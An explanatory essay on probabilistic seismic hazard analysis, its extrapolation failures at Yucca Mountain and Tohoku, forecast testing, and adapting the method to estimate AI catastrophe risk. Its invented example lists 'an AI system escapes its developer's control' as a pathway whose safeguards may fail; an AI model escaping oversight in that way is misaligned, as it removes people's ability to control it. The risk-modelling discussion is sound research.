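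The maximum magnitude is largely an extrapolation. A fault's size limits the earthquake it can produce, but an analyst still has to judge how much of the fault could break at once. Cornell acknowledged that there were too few large earthquakes to confirm his magnitude formula, or any other, at high magnitudes. The extreme tail of shaking is also an extrapolation, because very few records lie three standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve.

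Sometimes a fault's earthquake rate is taken from another fault. In Cornell's main example, an imaginary site has two faults nearby, and the closer one has no recorded earthquakes. He gave it the same rate per kilometre as the other fault because the two were geologically similar. By the figures in his table, the closer fault accounts for about 40% of the yearly chance of exceeding a high level of acceleration. Setting its rate to zero would also have been an assumption, and a much less cautious one.

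### Shaking of 11 g at Yucca Mountain

The United States chose Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as the underground repository for its most radioactive waste. Analysts had to consider events with as little as a one in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years, or one in 100 million a year. Several dozen scientists, engineers and analysts completed a three-year hazard analysis in 1998. They focused on shaking with a yearly chance of one in 10,000, for which the peak acceleration was about 0.7 g.

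Analysts later extended the same curves to much lower probabilities. The curves gave a peak ground acceleration of 3 g and a peak ground speed of 3 metres per second for a yearly chance of one in a million, 6 g and 6.5 metres per second for one in 10 million, and 11 g and 13 metres per second for one in 100 million. One station had recorded 2.6 metres per second in the Chi-Chi earthquake, but no instrument had recorded shaking near the top of these ranges. Most qualified seismologists thought such shaking physically impossible, according to Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2013), in *Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain*.

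A chance of one in 100 million a year corresponds to a return period of 100 million years, roughly ten times the age of the mountain. The figure still has meaning because much of the rarity comes from the faults, which produce large earthquakes only every 50,000 to 100,000 years. Hanks and colleagues point out that shaking at the one-in-a-million level therefore only has to be among the strongest 1 in 10 or 1 in 20 that such an earthquake could cause. By the same arithmetic, shaking at the one-in-100-million level has to be among the strongest 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, a little over three standard deviations above the median. In Baker's teaching model, shaking three standard deviations above the median is about 5.5 times as strong as the median. The bell curve has no upper end, so the calculated shaking keeps growing as the probability falls.

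Stamatakos attributes much of the excess to the experts treating shaking measured at many sites as if it came from many earthquakes at one site. They in effect counted permanent differences between sites, such as harder or softer rock, as randomness at Yucca Mountain. This widened the bell curve and made extreme shaking look more likely.

One expert's doubts raised the figures further. *Report of the Workshop on Extreme Ground Motions at Yucca Mountain* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2006) recounts that Anderson, one of the seven specialists on shaking, greatly widened his range of uncertainty late in the study. He thought all the models might be wrong, and he was concerned that delicately balanced rocks in the area suggested weaker past shaking than the models implied. But he widened the range equally in both directions, and the higher values raised the average hazard. At one in a million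 a year, his estimates alone accounted for about half the acceleration hazard. None of the seven had set an upper limit on shaking, and none knew what their models implied at such low probabilities, because the study had focused on one in 10,000 a year.

### How analysts responded

Some people on the project argued that the extreme figures did not matter as long as the repository still met its safety standard. Leon Reiter of the US Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board disagreed, saying that unrealistic shaking estimates could distort the analysts' understanding of the repository, add unreasonable costs and damage scientific confidence in the work. In 2003 the Department of Energy set up a committee on the problem and later funded a five-year research programme at $1 million a year.

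Some of the researchers looked for a physical limit on how strong the shaking could be. Andrews, Hanks and Whitney (2007), in *Physical limits on ground motion at Yucca Mountain*, modelled extreme earthquakes on the fault at the foot of the mountain, choosing ruptures whose waves would reinforce one another at the repository. In the model, the ground there reached 5.8 metres per second if the rock stayed perfectly elastic and 3.6 if it could yield. By either figure, the 13 metres per second in the extended hazard curve was impossible.

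Other researchers looked for evidence that strong shaking had not happened at the site. The volcanic rock at the repository level contains gas bubbles about 12 million years old, and strong shaking would have damaged the rock around them. Hanks and colleagues found no such damage, so they thought it unlikely that the ground there had ever moved faster than 1 to 2 metres per second. Elsewhere in Nevada, underground nuclear tests had shattered cliffs by moving the ground at about 5 metres per second. The west face of Yucca Mountain had no comparable debris, which implied that it had not been shaken that strongly for at least 250,000 years.

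The balanced rocks gave evidence about more ordinary shaking. A stack called Tripod has roughly even odds of toppling at 0.2 metres per second, and the committee estimated that it had been precarious for 60,000 to 75,000 years. If the average curve from 1998 were right, Tripod should have fallen long ago. The committee had to lower that curve more than twentyfold to give Tripod even a 5% chance of surviving. This evidence is much weaker if Tripod became precarious only 15,000 years ago, the minimum the committee considered. But newer shaking models, based on many more records, also gave lower hazard. Hanks and colleagues concluded that the 1998 average was significantly too high even at probabilities between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 a year, which include the level the study was designed for.

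The committee would not cut off the bell curve at two or three standard deviations because it knew of no analysis that justified it. Stamatakos and two colleagues later found that very high accelerations in the aftershocks of the Chi-Chi earthquake were rarer than a bell curve implied, which supports a thinner tail but not a sharp cut. In 2009 the Department of Energy lowered its hazard curves at very low probabilities, using limits on the strain the rock could bear and the stress an earthquake could release.

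The 11 g and the 0.7 g came from the same formula, and nothing in the calculation indicated that the 11 g was less trustworthy. Analysts became suspicious of the 11 g because of what they knew about the strength of rock and the history of recorded shaking.

### When the extrapolation is defensible

PSHA can give a reasonable probability for shaking that nobody has felt at a site because seismologists have four kinds of support for the extrapolation. A forecaster of AI catastrophe using the same method would need an equivalent of each.

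A region with no recorded magnitude 7 earthquake may have had hundreds of smaller ones, and analysts can use the Gutenberg–Richter relation to estimate the rate of large earthquakes from the rate of small ones. This works only if large and small earthquakes follow the same relation, and on some faults they may not. In a rival model, close to the thinking behind the Parkfield prediction, certain faults repeatedly produce large earthquakes of similar size, more often than the Gutenberg–Richter relation implies. An analyst who extrapolated from the small earthquakes on such a fault would underestimate the chance of a large one.

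**Physical limits.** The size of a fault limits the magnitude of its earthquakes, and the strength of rock limits the shaking. Baker considers the limit on shaking irrelevant to ordinary buildings and bridges, because engineers design them for shaking with a return period of a few thousand years at most. That limit becomes essential at the much lower probabilities used for Yucca Mountain.

Faults speed up and slow down, but slowly enough that a constant long-term rate is a reasonable approximation over a 50-year forecast. The Bare Mountain fault, near Yucca Mountain, once moved nearly 100 times as fast as it does now, but that was more than five million years ago. Cornell knew that assuming random timing ignores aftershocks and the gradual build-up of strain. He accepted the assumption because the records of large earthquakes, without aftershocks, did not clearly contradict it, and because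 few regions had enough data to support a more complicated model. His method also allows the rate to vary with time if the forecaster can specify how.

**Data from similar places.** Few sites have enough records of strong shaking for their own model, so analysts have to decide which other places are similar enough to borrow data from. Borrowed data made the hazard at Yucca Mountain look too high, and data from places with unusually weak shaking would make it look too low. In 2015 Baker saw little hope of greatly reducing the scatter in shaking models soon. Stamatakos describes newer models that remove some of this scatter by separately estimating the effects of each site and of the rock between it and the fault. Much of what had counted as aleatory variability then becomes epistemic uncertainty about those effects. Analysts can reduce that uncertainty by recording earthquakes at the site,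 even small ones.

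## How have earthquake forecasts and hazard maps done when tested?

The analysts at Yucca Mountain could defend each step of their calculation, but at very low probabilities it still gave impossible levels of shaking. Seismologists therefore also compare forecasts with what happens afterwards. A prediction is simple to check because the earthquake either happens or doesn't. A forecast of 10% is compatible with both outcomes, so it is less clear what would show that it was wrong.

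### How a probability can be wrong

A hundred comparable outcomes are much stronger evidence about a 10% forecast than a single outcome is, but it is hard to decide which outcomes are comparable. In *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems*, Marzocchi and Jordan (2014) use the term "experimental concept" for an agreed set of observations, some of them still in the future, that the testers treat as interchangeable, so that the order of the results makes no difference. A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti then guarantees that such a sequence has a definite long-run frequency, even though nobody knows what it is. A model's probability becomes a claim about that frequency, and data can contradict it.

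L'Aquila supplies only one observation every 50 years, which is whether the shaking passed 0.26 g. Testers could get more observations by grouping many Italian towns and checking whether the shaking in each passed the level that the map gives a 10% chance of being exceeded there. They would have to judge that the towns don't differ in any important way that the map hasn't already allowed for. Somebody could dispute that judgment, but it doesn't come from the model under test, so testers can apply the same experimental concept to rival models.

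Suppose several models give chances between 5% and 15%, with an average of 10%. Testers watch 100 sites for 50 years, and the sites are far enough apart that no earthquake shakes two of them. If 10% is right, about ten sites should exceed their level, and the chance of 18 or more is only 1%. A result of 18 would therefore count against the average but not against the whole set of models, because the chance of 18 or more is about 24% under the 15% model. Even under that model, the chance of 30 or more is roughly one in 10,000. If 30 sites exceeded their level, the true frequency would almost certainly lie outside the range covered by all the models, which Marzocchi and Jordan call an ontological error.

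Marzocchi and Montanari call a test of one curve, such as the average, "calibration", and a test that accounts for the spread between the models "validation". Both need data that nobody used to build the models. If the modellers did use the data, passing the test shows only that the model is consistent with them, and a bad model can pass by closely fitting the data used to build it. Most tests of hazard models are of this weaker kind because large earthquakes are so scarce.

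A set of models whose probabilities range from 0% to 100% would pass even a true validation test, but it would be useless to an engineer. Relative skill is also different from reliability, since the best-scoring model in a group may still be unreliable.

### Eleven years of daily forecasts in California

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international group of researchers, ran a prospective test in California from August 2007 to August 2018. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Research groups from five places, including Italy, Japan and New Zealand, gave their code to a testing centre, which ran it. Each midnight the models produced a forecast for the next 24 hours, using only earthquakes recorded up to then. All the models received the same earthquake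 catalogue, and nobody adjusted their parameters during the test, so no group could improve its model in response to poor results.

Bayona and colleagues compared 51,625 earthquake forecasts, from 27 models, with the 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more that followed. Each forecast gave the expected number of earthquakes in every 0.1 step of magnitude for each grid cell, about 10 km across. Their main results cover 21 models; the other six forecast only earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more.

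| Question | Test | Models that passed, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| How many earthquakes? | Poisson | 2 |
| How many earthquakes? | Negative binomial | 20 |
| Where? | Spatial test on days with earthquakes | 15 |
| How large? | The group's standard magnitude test | 21 |
| How large? | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, which compares the shapes of two distributions | 20 |

The two tests of number give opposite impressions because they allow for different amounts of random variation. The Poisson distribution suits events that occur independently, and its variance equals its mean. One version of ETAS, the aftershock model described earlier, forecast 678 earthquakes, and 579 occurred. To pass the Poisson test, the actual number had to be between roughly 627 and 729, so the model failed, although its forecast was only about 17% too high.

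Earthquakes aren't independent, since one large shock can bring dozens of others. The negative binomial distribution has a second parameter, which lets the variance be larger than the mean:

variance = mean / ν, with ν between 0 and 1

The testers estimated the variance from California's earlier earthquakes, counted over periods as long as the test. This test is fairer than the Poisson version, which a model with the right average rate can fail just because earthquakes cluster. It is also much easier to pass, and one model passed despite overestimating the number of earthquakes by about 44%. Passing therefore means only that the data could not rule out a model's total. Of the 21 models, 20 passed, but nine came within 20% of the observed number.

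The models that were worst at forecasting location erred in opposite ways. The same version of ETAS spread the probability over too wide an area, while the Short-Term Earthquake Probability (STEP) model put nearly all of it into a few cells and too little in the area around them.

The good results on magnitude mostly concern small earthquakes. If earthquakes become ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude, 597 of magnitude 3.95 or more should include about five of magnitude 6 or more and an average of only 0.5 of magnitude 7 or more. Eleven years of data are therefore enough to confirm the general pattern but provide little evidence of how often California has its largest earthquakes. The one model that failed the stricter magnitude test had forecast more earthquakes between magnitudes 6 and 7 than the usual pattern implies. No earthquake of magnitude 6 or more struck its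 region while it was running.

### The days that mattered most

Every model running at the time forecast too few earthquakes on the days when four major sequences struck. Three began with a large earthquake: magnitude 6.5 off Ferndale in January 2010, magnitude 7.2 at El Mayor–Cucapah that April, and magnitude 6.8 off Mendocino in March 2014. The fourth was a swarm, a burst of earthquakes without a single dominant shock, at Brawley in August 2012, with nine earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more on the first day.

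A forecast made at midnight could not include the aftershocks of an earthquake that had not yet happened. Once the sequences were under way, the models did much better. In the two weeks after the Ferndale, Brawley and Mendocino events, more than 80% of the models matched the daily counts, but after El Mayor–Cucapah, all of them forecast too few earthquakes for the first two days.

The experiment is good evidence that these models can describe how an aftershock sequence fades, but they did not give useful warning of a large first shock. A model could fail on all four of those days and still pass the 11-year test of the number of earthquakes, so the overall pass rate alone does not show these failures.

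Bayona and colleagues also compared the models with a map of earthquake rates that never changed. Between January 2009 and September 2010, the two leading models outscored the map by about 5.85 for each cell where an earthquake occurred. The score is a natural logarithm, so this is equivalent to giving the observed pattern about 350 times as much probability per active cell. Between July and October 2012, when the Brawley swarm struck, even the best models were not significantly better than the map.

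Similar models have had mixed results in New Zealand. ETAS forecast a total number of earthquakes consistent with the number observed in the six months after the 2010 Darfield earthquake, a period that included the deadly Christchurch earthquake. ETAS and STEP both forecast too many earthquakes in the three months after the 2016 Kaikōura earthquake.

### Tohoku and the hazard map

A next-day forecast can be tested every day, but testing a 50-year hazard map takes much longer. The map's 475-year level is the shaking that each site has a 10% chance of exceeding in 50 years, so on average a tenth of the sites should exceed their level in that time. One town that shakes harder than its mapped level therefore doesn't refute the map. If no site in a large region exceeded its level in 50 years, that would be a reason to suspect that the mapped levels are too high.

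On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Tohoku, in north-eastern Japan, sent a tsunami over 10-metre sea walls and left more than 19,000 people dead or missing. The government's seismologists had given a 99% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 off Miyagi, part of that coast, within 30 years. The Tohoku earthquake released about 150 times as much energy as that. In *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, Stein, Geller and Liu (2012) point out that the 2010 national map gave less than a 0.1% chance in 30 years of shaking at "6-lower" on the Japanese intensity scale, which can damage even well-built structures, yet such shaking occurred within two years.

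Japan's hazard map showed the highest hazard along the Nankai Trough, but the earthquakes that had killed ten or more people in Japan since 1979 had struck places with relatively low ratings. Geller concluded from this that the map and the methods behind it should be discarded.

Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012), in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard*, replied that the critics had confused where earthquakes occur with the chance of strong shaking at a given site. Areas with low ratings can cover most of a country, so strong shaking somewhere in them can be likely even though it is unlikely at any one site. Suppose one district has a 60% chance of strong shaking and a hundred others have a 1% chance each. On average, the hundred low-rated districts will have one case in total, and the high-rated district will have 0.6. Deadly earthquakes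 in low-rated places are therefore surprising only if they outnumber the total the ratings predict. A list of deadly earthquakes also depends on where people live and how well they build, so it partly measures risk rather than hazard.

This reply is sound against the list of earthquakes since 1979, but it does not justify the Tohoku part of the map. In *Revision of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Assessment for Japan* (2012), Fujiwara, Morikawa and colleagues, who had worked on the national maps, compared recordings of the earthquake with the map of shaking that had a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. In Miyagi that map showed 6-lower or 6-upper, which covered nearly all the observed shaking. The map therefore implied a chance of about 1.2% or more in 30 years of at least 6-lower there, so the figure of less than 0.1% can't apply to the whole coast. In Fukushima and northern Ibaraki,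 instruments recorded 6-upper where the map showed only 5-lower or 5-upper, which Fujiwara and colleagues called a clear underestimate.

They mainly blamed the list of possible earthquakes. The mapmakers had divided the sea floor off the coast into regions and assumed that large earthquakes of similar size recur within each one. For the remaining, less regular earthquakes, the mapmakers set each region's maximum magnitude at the largest in the historical record. Some people had warned that this maximum could be too low, but many others opposed going beyond the record. The 2011 earthquake broke five of these regions together.

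Stein and colleagues explain why so many seismologists found the low limit plausible. In 1980 researchers noticed that all known magnitude 9 earthquakes came from places where young sea floor was sliding quickly under another plate, but the sea floor off Tohoku is old. The pattern came from only a handful of cases, because such earthquakes happen less than once a decade worldwide and reliable measurements of them go back only to about 1950. The magnitude 9.3 Sumatra earthquake in 2004 contradicted the pattern. Researchers had also found deposits from a great tsunami that struck Tohoku in 869, and satellite positioning showed strain building up faster than the old view implied. The mapmakers had not yet fully accounted for this evidence.

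The Tohoku earthquake revealed a serious failure in the inputs to Japan's national model, which did not include a magnitude 9 earthquake there. Nobody could have learned of the danger from the spread of the model's results. Fujiwara and colleagues' revised model added an earthquake of this type with an average interval of 600 years. Applied to 1 January 2011, the revised model gives about a 15% chance of such an earthquake in the following 30 years. They made that calculation after the earthquake, so it is consistent with what happened but is not a successful forecast.

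### How badly can a correct map seem to do?

Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017), in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*, argue that seismologists should abandon the method. They say it assumes that earthquakes happen at random or repeat regularly, when real ones cluster. They also argue that the frequency of past earthquakes can estimate a probability only if earthquakes come from a random process, and that nobody has shown they do. They say the method doesn't work in practice either, citing Tohoku and the 1988 Spitak earthquake in Armenia.

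The critics are right about clustering, as the Poisson results in California illustrate. How much clustering undermines a 50-year map depends on the site and on whether the analyst has removed aftershocks from the count. Marzocchi and Jordan's framework partly addresses the objection about probability, because it only requires testers to agree on which observations to treat as interchangeable. Earthquakes don't have to be random in the way dice rolls are. The critics could still ask why the next 50 years should be interchangeable with the last few centuries.

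The argument from practice depends on how often a correct map would also appear to fail. In *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations* (2018), Vanneste, Seth Stein (the lead critic after Tohoku) and colleagues calculated this using an imaginary region whose map was correct by construction. They generated 1,000 random earthquake histories, each 2,500 years long, with ten versions of the shaking for each history. They did this once for a quiet region like north-western Europe and once for a region 100 times as active, like California. Then they counted the sites where shaking had exceeded the map's 500-year level.

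After 50 years, the average share of sites where shaking had exceeded the mapped level was 10%, as it should be. But in the quiet region, the share in individual histories ranged from almost none to about 90%. Most histories there contained no large earthquake, and a few contained one that shook many sites at once. A magnitude 6 earthquake in the quiet region exceeded the mapped level at about 12% of sites on average. An earthquake of the same magnitude in the active region exceeded it at 0.24% of sites, because the mapped level there was much higher.

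Thousands of sites therefore provide far fewer than thousands of independent tests. In the quiet region, a map could show shaking 93% too low or more than 200% too high, and 50 years of counting exceedances would not reveal the error at the usual level of confidence. In the active region, errors between about 20% too low and 30% too high would go undetected. Vanneste and colleagues think even that is optimistic, because they allowed no earthquake above magnitude 7.1.

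They conclude that the method is internally consistent, and that it is often impossible to tell a bad map from bad luck. They treat Tohoku as one of the cases where the inputs were wrong. This weakens the critics' argument from a list of surprising earthquakes, but decades without a surprise are equally poor evidence that a map is right. Mulargia and colleagues themselves note that many test data sets are too small to have much statistical power.

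Longer records help somewhat in testing hazard maps. Two researchers found that the strongest shaking recorded in Japan over 500 years agreed with the country's 2008 hazard map. *Verification of the Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Maps for Japan* (Koketsu and Kondo, 2018) compared mapped and observed shaking over periods of only 30 years, starting in 1890, 1920, 1950 and 1980. The correlation was positive but very weak, and it improved when they used 100 years. Koketsu and Kondo think 30 years is too short for strong shaking to reach enough places. But mapmakers also use historical earthquakes to build their maps, so the 500-year comparison is closer to a test of consistency than to validation.

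### A map that is harder to exceed

The Russian seismologist Vladimir Kossobokov has proposed replacing the global probabilistic maps with a much simpler one, based only on the largest earthquake observed in each place from 1900 to 1999. He described it at a Moscow seminar in March 2026 (Kudryavtseva, 2026). He and two colleagues compared the map with strong shallow earthquakes from 2000 to 2025 and found it many times "safer" than the probabilistic maps.

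Shaking will seldom exceed a map that shows the worst case everywhere, so this comparison favours maps that overstate the hazard over accurate ones. Shaking is supposed to exceed a 10%-in-50-years map at some sites. The team also built the new map after the March 2025 Myanmar earthquake, when most of the test data already existed, so the test was not prospective. Using the largest earthquake on record as the guide to future ones is also close to the mistake made at Tohoku.

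Several of Kossobokov's colleagues agreed with his criticisms but not his conclusion. Pyotr Shebalin, who directs the institute where Kossobokov works, said that money for earthquake protection is limited and that a probability for the next 50 years, about the life of an ordinary building, helps decide where to spend it. Alexey Zavyalov said that shaking in Russia had mostly stayed within the limits on the national maps. Mulargia and colleagues hold a different view from Kossobokov. They think no existing method gives reliable estimates of hazard, and that officials should openly treat safety levels as a political choice between uncertain costs and uncertain risks.

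### Rocks that have not fallen

Precariously balanced rocks provide a much longer record than instruments or written history. A tall boulder on a narrow base falls if the ground shakes hard enough, so one that is still standing is evidence that such shaking has not happened since it became unstable. To use the rock as a test, investigators estimate how likely it is to topple at each level of shaking and how long it has been precarious. They combine the toppling chances with the hazard curve to get κ, the number of times a year that shaking should knock the rock over. The chance that it survives for T years is then

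exp(−κT)

The 1998 hazard curve had to be cut more than twentyfold to give Tripod, a rock stack near Yucca Mountain, even a 5% chance of surviving. A 5% chance corresponds to κT = 3, where κT is the expected number of times shaking would have toppled the stack. On the original curve, κT was therefore more than 60.

If Tripod became precarious only 15,000 years ago, instead of at least 60,000, the same calculation gives a cut of only about four- or fivefold. Selection is also a problem, because investigators look for rocks that are still standing. If each stack had a 5% chance of surviving, about one in 20 would remain, and investigators would find that one. Selection can't plausibly explain the survival of a stack whose chance was as low as exp(−60), so the evidence against the original curve is much stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

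Balanced rocks can show that a hazard estimate is too high but not that it is too low, because a fallen rock could have toppled for reasons other than an earthquake. To find underestimates, geologists need traces of events that did happen, like the sand that the tsunami of 869 left in Tohoku.

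## Can an AI catastrophe estimate be written in the same form?

Nothing in the hazard integral is specific to earthquakes. For each source, analysts multiply the rate of dangerous events by the chance that an event's effect exceeds a chosen level, then add up the sources. Researchers have adapted PSHA to tsunamis and volcanoes. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) adapts it to power grids, where the danger is that the current's frequency moves too far from its normal value. All three adaptations use the same mathematics with different physical models.

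Nobody seems to have published a full PSHA for AI catastrophe. It would need a list of pathways (causal chains from an AI capability or failure to harm above a threshold), with a yearly rate for each. It would also need a hazard curve covering several levels of harm and a logic tree (a set of weighted alternative models or values). Several groups have built parts of this, mostly for cyberattacks.

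### Translating the terms

| Earthquakes | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Source, such as a fault | Pathway |
| Yearly rate of earthquakes on the source | Yearly rate of failures or attacks that start down the pathway |
| Magnitude | Severity of the initial failure |
| Chance that shaking passes a given level | Chance that safeguards fail and harm passes a given threshold |
| Hazard curve for one site | Chance of passing each level of harm anywhere in the world |

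With these replacements, the yearly rate of events that cause harm greater than h is

λ(h) = Σᵢ νᵢ ∫ P(H > h | s) fᵢ(s) ds

- νᵢ is the yearly rate at which pathway i starts.
- s is the severity of the initial failure, and fᵢ(s) is its probability density on that pathway.
- H is the harm that results.
- P(H > h | s) is the chance that a failure of severity s gets past the safeguards and causes harm greater than h.

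Distance has no exact equivalent in an AI catastrophe estimate. The closest is the number of defences between the failure and the people it could hurt, and the last term of the formula includes their effect.

Severity is hard to translate because AI researchers have no scale for how serious a failure was at the start. Seismologists can calculate an earthquake's magnitude from instrument readings without knowing what it damaged. If AI researchers rate a failure by the harm it eventually caused, the formula becomes circular. In practice, they use a single average chance of harm for each pathway or step.

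The AI estimate also has to include more, because PSHA estimates only the shaking. A forecaster estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe has to estimate the harm, and so has to estimate how many people are exposed and how well protected they are.

### A threshold from California law

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, provides a usable value for h. It requires developers of the most advanced AI models to assess "catastrophic risk", which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises as risk that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

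SB 53's threshold is much easier to apply than "doom" or "really, really badly" because deaths and dollars can be counted. But it is low compared with the events Christiano and Hubinger had in mind. An accident that killed 51 people would cross it, as would extinction, so the probability of crossing it is only an upper limit on the probability of extinction. Forecasters could address this by calculating several points on the curve, such as 50 deaths, a million deaths and extinction.

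They would also need to require that the $1 billion come from a single event, because cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year and would otherwise pass the threshold every year. "Contribute to" could also include an attacker who used AI for a step that was easy without it. A stricter rule would count only harm that would not have happened without the AI system.

The definition doesn't set an acceptable probability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that American aviation rules both define the failure and set an acceptable probability for it. Failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

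### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. It has three pathways to harm above the SB 53 threshold.

| Pathway | Starts per year | Chance that harm passes the threshold | Catastrophes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI in a serious attack on infrastructure | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| An AI system running an essential service makes a major error | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
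| An AI system escapes its developer's control | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Total | | | 0.004 |

At a constant rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 1 − exp(−0.004 × 10), or 3.9%.

Suppose the safeguards expected to stop nine out of ten escaped systems turn out to be useless. The chance in the third row rises from 0.1 to 1, that pathway's rate rises to 0.01 a year, and the total rises to 0.013. The ten-year probability is then 12.2%, even though AI systems escape no more often. An error in the other direction matters much less. If the chance were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the ten-year probability would fall only to 3.1%.

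The estimate in the earthquake example varied much less when the rate of the largest earthquakes changed. Seismologists can also use recordings to estimate the chance of strong shaking, but there are no records of advanced AI systems escaping and either being stopped or not, so the 0.1 would have to come mainly from judgment.

### Rates that change

A constant rate is a poor approximation for AI over even five years, but the formula doesn't require one. If the rate at time t is λ(t), the chance of at least one event in T years is

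P = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt)

Suppose the rate is 0.004 in the first year and doubles every year. Over five years the rates are 0.004, 0.008, 0.016, 0.032 and 0.064, which add up to 0.124. More than half of that sum comes from the fifth year. The probability of at least one catastrophe in the five years is 11.7%, compared with 2.0% if the rate had stayed at 0.004.

If the doubling went on for ten years, the probability would be 98%. The starting rate would then hardly matter, and the forecast would mainly be a claim about how long the doubling lasts. Evidence that AI capabilities are growing quickly would support some increase in the rate of catastrophes, but it would not show that the rate doubles. The rate also depends on who uses the systems, what they connect them to, and whether safeguards improve at the same speed.

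This formula is suitable for estimating the chance of a first catastrophe. It would be a bad guide to how many would follow, because governments and companies would almost certainly act differently after the first.

### Where existing models get their numbers

For decades, nuclear engineers have estimated the chance of rare accidents with probabilistic risk assessment, which traces the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method doesn't carry over directly to AI. Engineers can divide a power network into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their known failure rates, but they can't divide a neural network this way. A neural network may also fail in ways its designers never considered, and developers keep changing it.

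Wisakanto and colleagues therefore give assessors a structured list covering an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can access and which parts of society it could affect. The assessors trace chains from these features to possible harms, and also work backwards from the harms. To estimate likelihood, they multiply the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. They use tests of the system where they can, but they still have to use judgment to place each scenario in a broad probability band instead of giving it an exact probability.

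The broad bands suit the evidence, but multiplying them gives a much broader band. If each of the three chances is between 1% and 10%, their product is between one in a million and one in a thousand.

Murray and Barrett's group, at the safety organisation SaferAI, try to base their risk estimates more closely on measured quantities. They define risk as how often an attack or failure starts, times the chance that every step succeeds, times the harm. For an attack, they calculate the first term from the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year. They first use statistics and past cases to estimate the risk in a world without useful AI, then use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to estimate how much AI adds.

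Benchmarks measure only what a model can do, so estimating how many attacks will succeed also requires expert elicitation. The group asks specialists, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in writing the malware if it used a model that could solve tasks up to a given level of difficulty. Each specialist gives a best guess, a plausible range and a level of confidence, then revises them after discussing the answers with the others. A computer draws values from the ranges many times to produce a distribution for the total.

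To check their reviewers, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one expert, and the altered probabilities were for attacks without AI, which can be compared with past cases.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

The largest application so far is to cybercrime. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built models of nine attack scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They approached 43 specialists. Nine agreed to take part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security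 experts.

Both the human and the simulated experts estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack, were as much as 70% lower. When the researchers combined all the estimates, the increase in risk from AI was much larger using the human experts' answers, in some cases more than ten times as large.

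With the best AI models of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two. Murray and colleagues attribute the falls partly to the simulated experts, who thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the narrower ranges those experts gave. A narrower range can cut off the very large losses that pull up an average, so some of the fall comes from the method and not from AI. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The simulated estimates for eight of the scenarios are especially weak evidence.

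The models calculate expected yearly losses, so even accurate figures would not answer the SB 53 question. An expected loss of $10 million a year could mean losing $10 million every year or a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion, and only the second comes near the threshold. The researchers recognise that officials may prefer to know the chance of exceeding a given loss, and that the study's specialists were poorly placed to estimate rare, extreme losses.

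### Bayesian networks

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) begins with the thresholds that AI companies set for themselves. It finds that many depend on words such as "meaningful" or "significant", and that they generally lack explicit probabilities. One of the clearer definitions of harm is xAI's, which refers to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack.

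They propose estimating the chance of crossing a threshold with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the variables that influence it. In a network for phishing, the quality of AI-written messages might affect the chance that someone clicks on a link, which affects the chance of a theft. When a new model writes better messages in a test, the software recalculates every probability that depends on message quality.

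Where data are scarce, the modeller can treat an expert's opinion as if it were a small set of observations. Suppose an expert thinks 20% of attacks succeed, and the modeller counts this as ten observed attacks, two of them successful. If investigators then record 90 real attacks, of which nine succeed, the combined estimate is 11 in 100, or 11%, and the expert's guess has little effect. This works well for phishing, which happens constantly. For an AI takeover there are no real cases to add, so the estimate remains the expert's guess.

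### What the models leave out

Nobody can list every pathway to catastrophe. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop of 22 specialists, who suggested that many current methods therefore give, in effect, a lower bound on the risk. Modellers can add a "leak" term for causes they haven't thought of, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero to keep their models simple. In the invented example, a leak of 0.004 a year would raise the ten-year probability from 3.9% to 7.7%.

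Seismologists can allow for unknown faults by using the earthquakes recorded in the area. An AI forecaster can add a leak term for pathways missing from the list, but has no comparable record for choosing its size, unless small AI incidents turn out to be a guide to large ones. The total for the listed pathways is also not a reliable lower bound if the forecaster has overestimated their probabilities. If those estimates are sound, a high total is a good reason to act, but a low total can't show that a system is safe, because the list may be incomplete.

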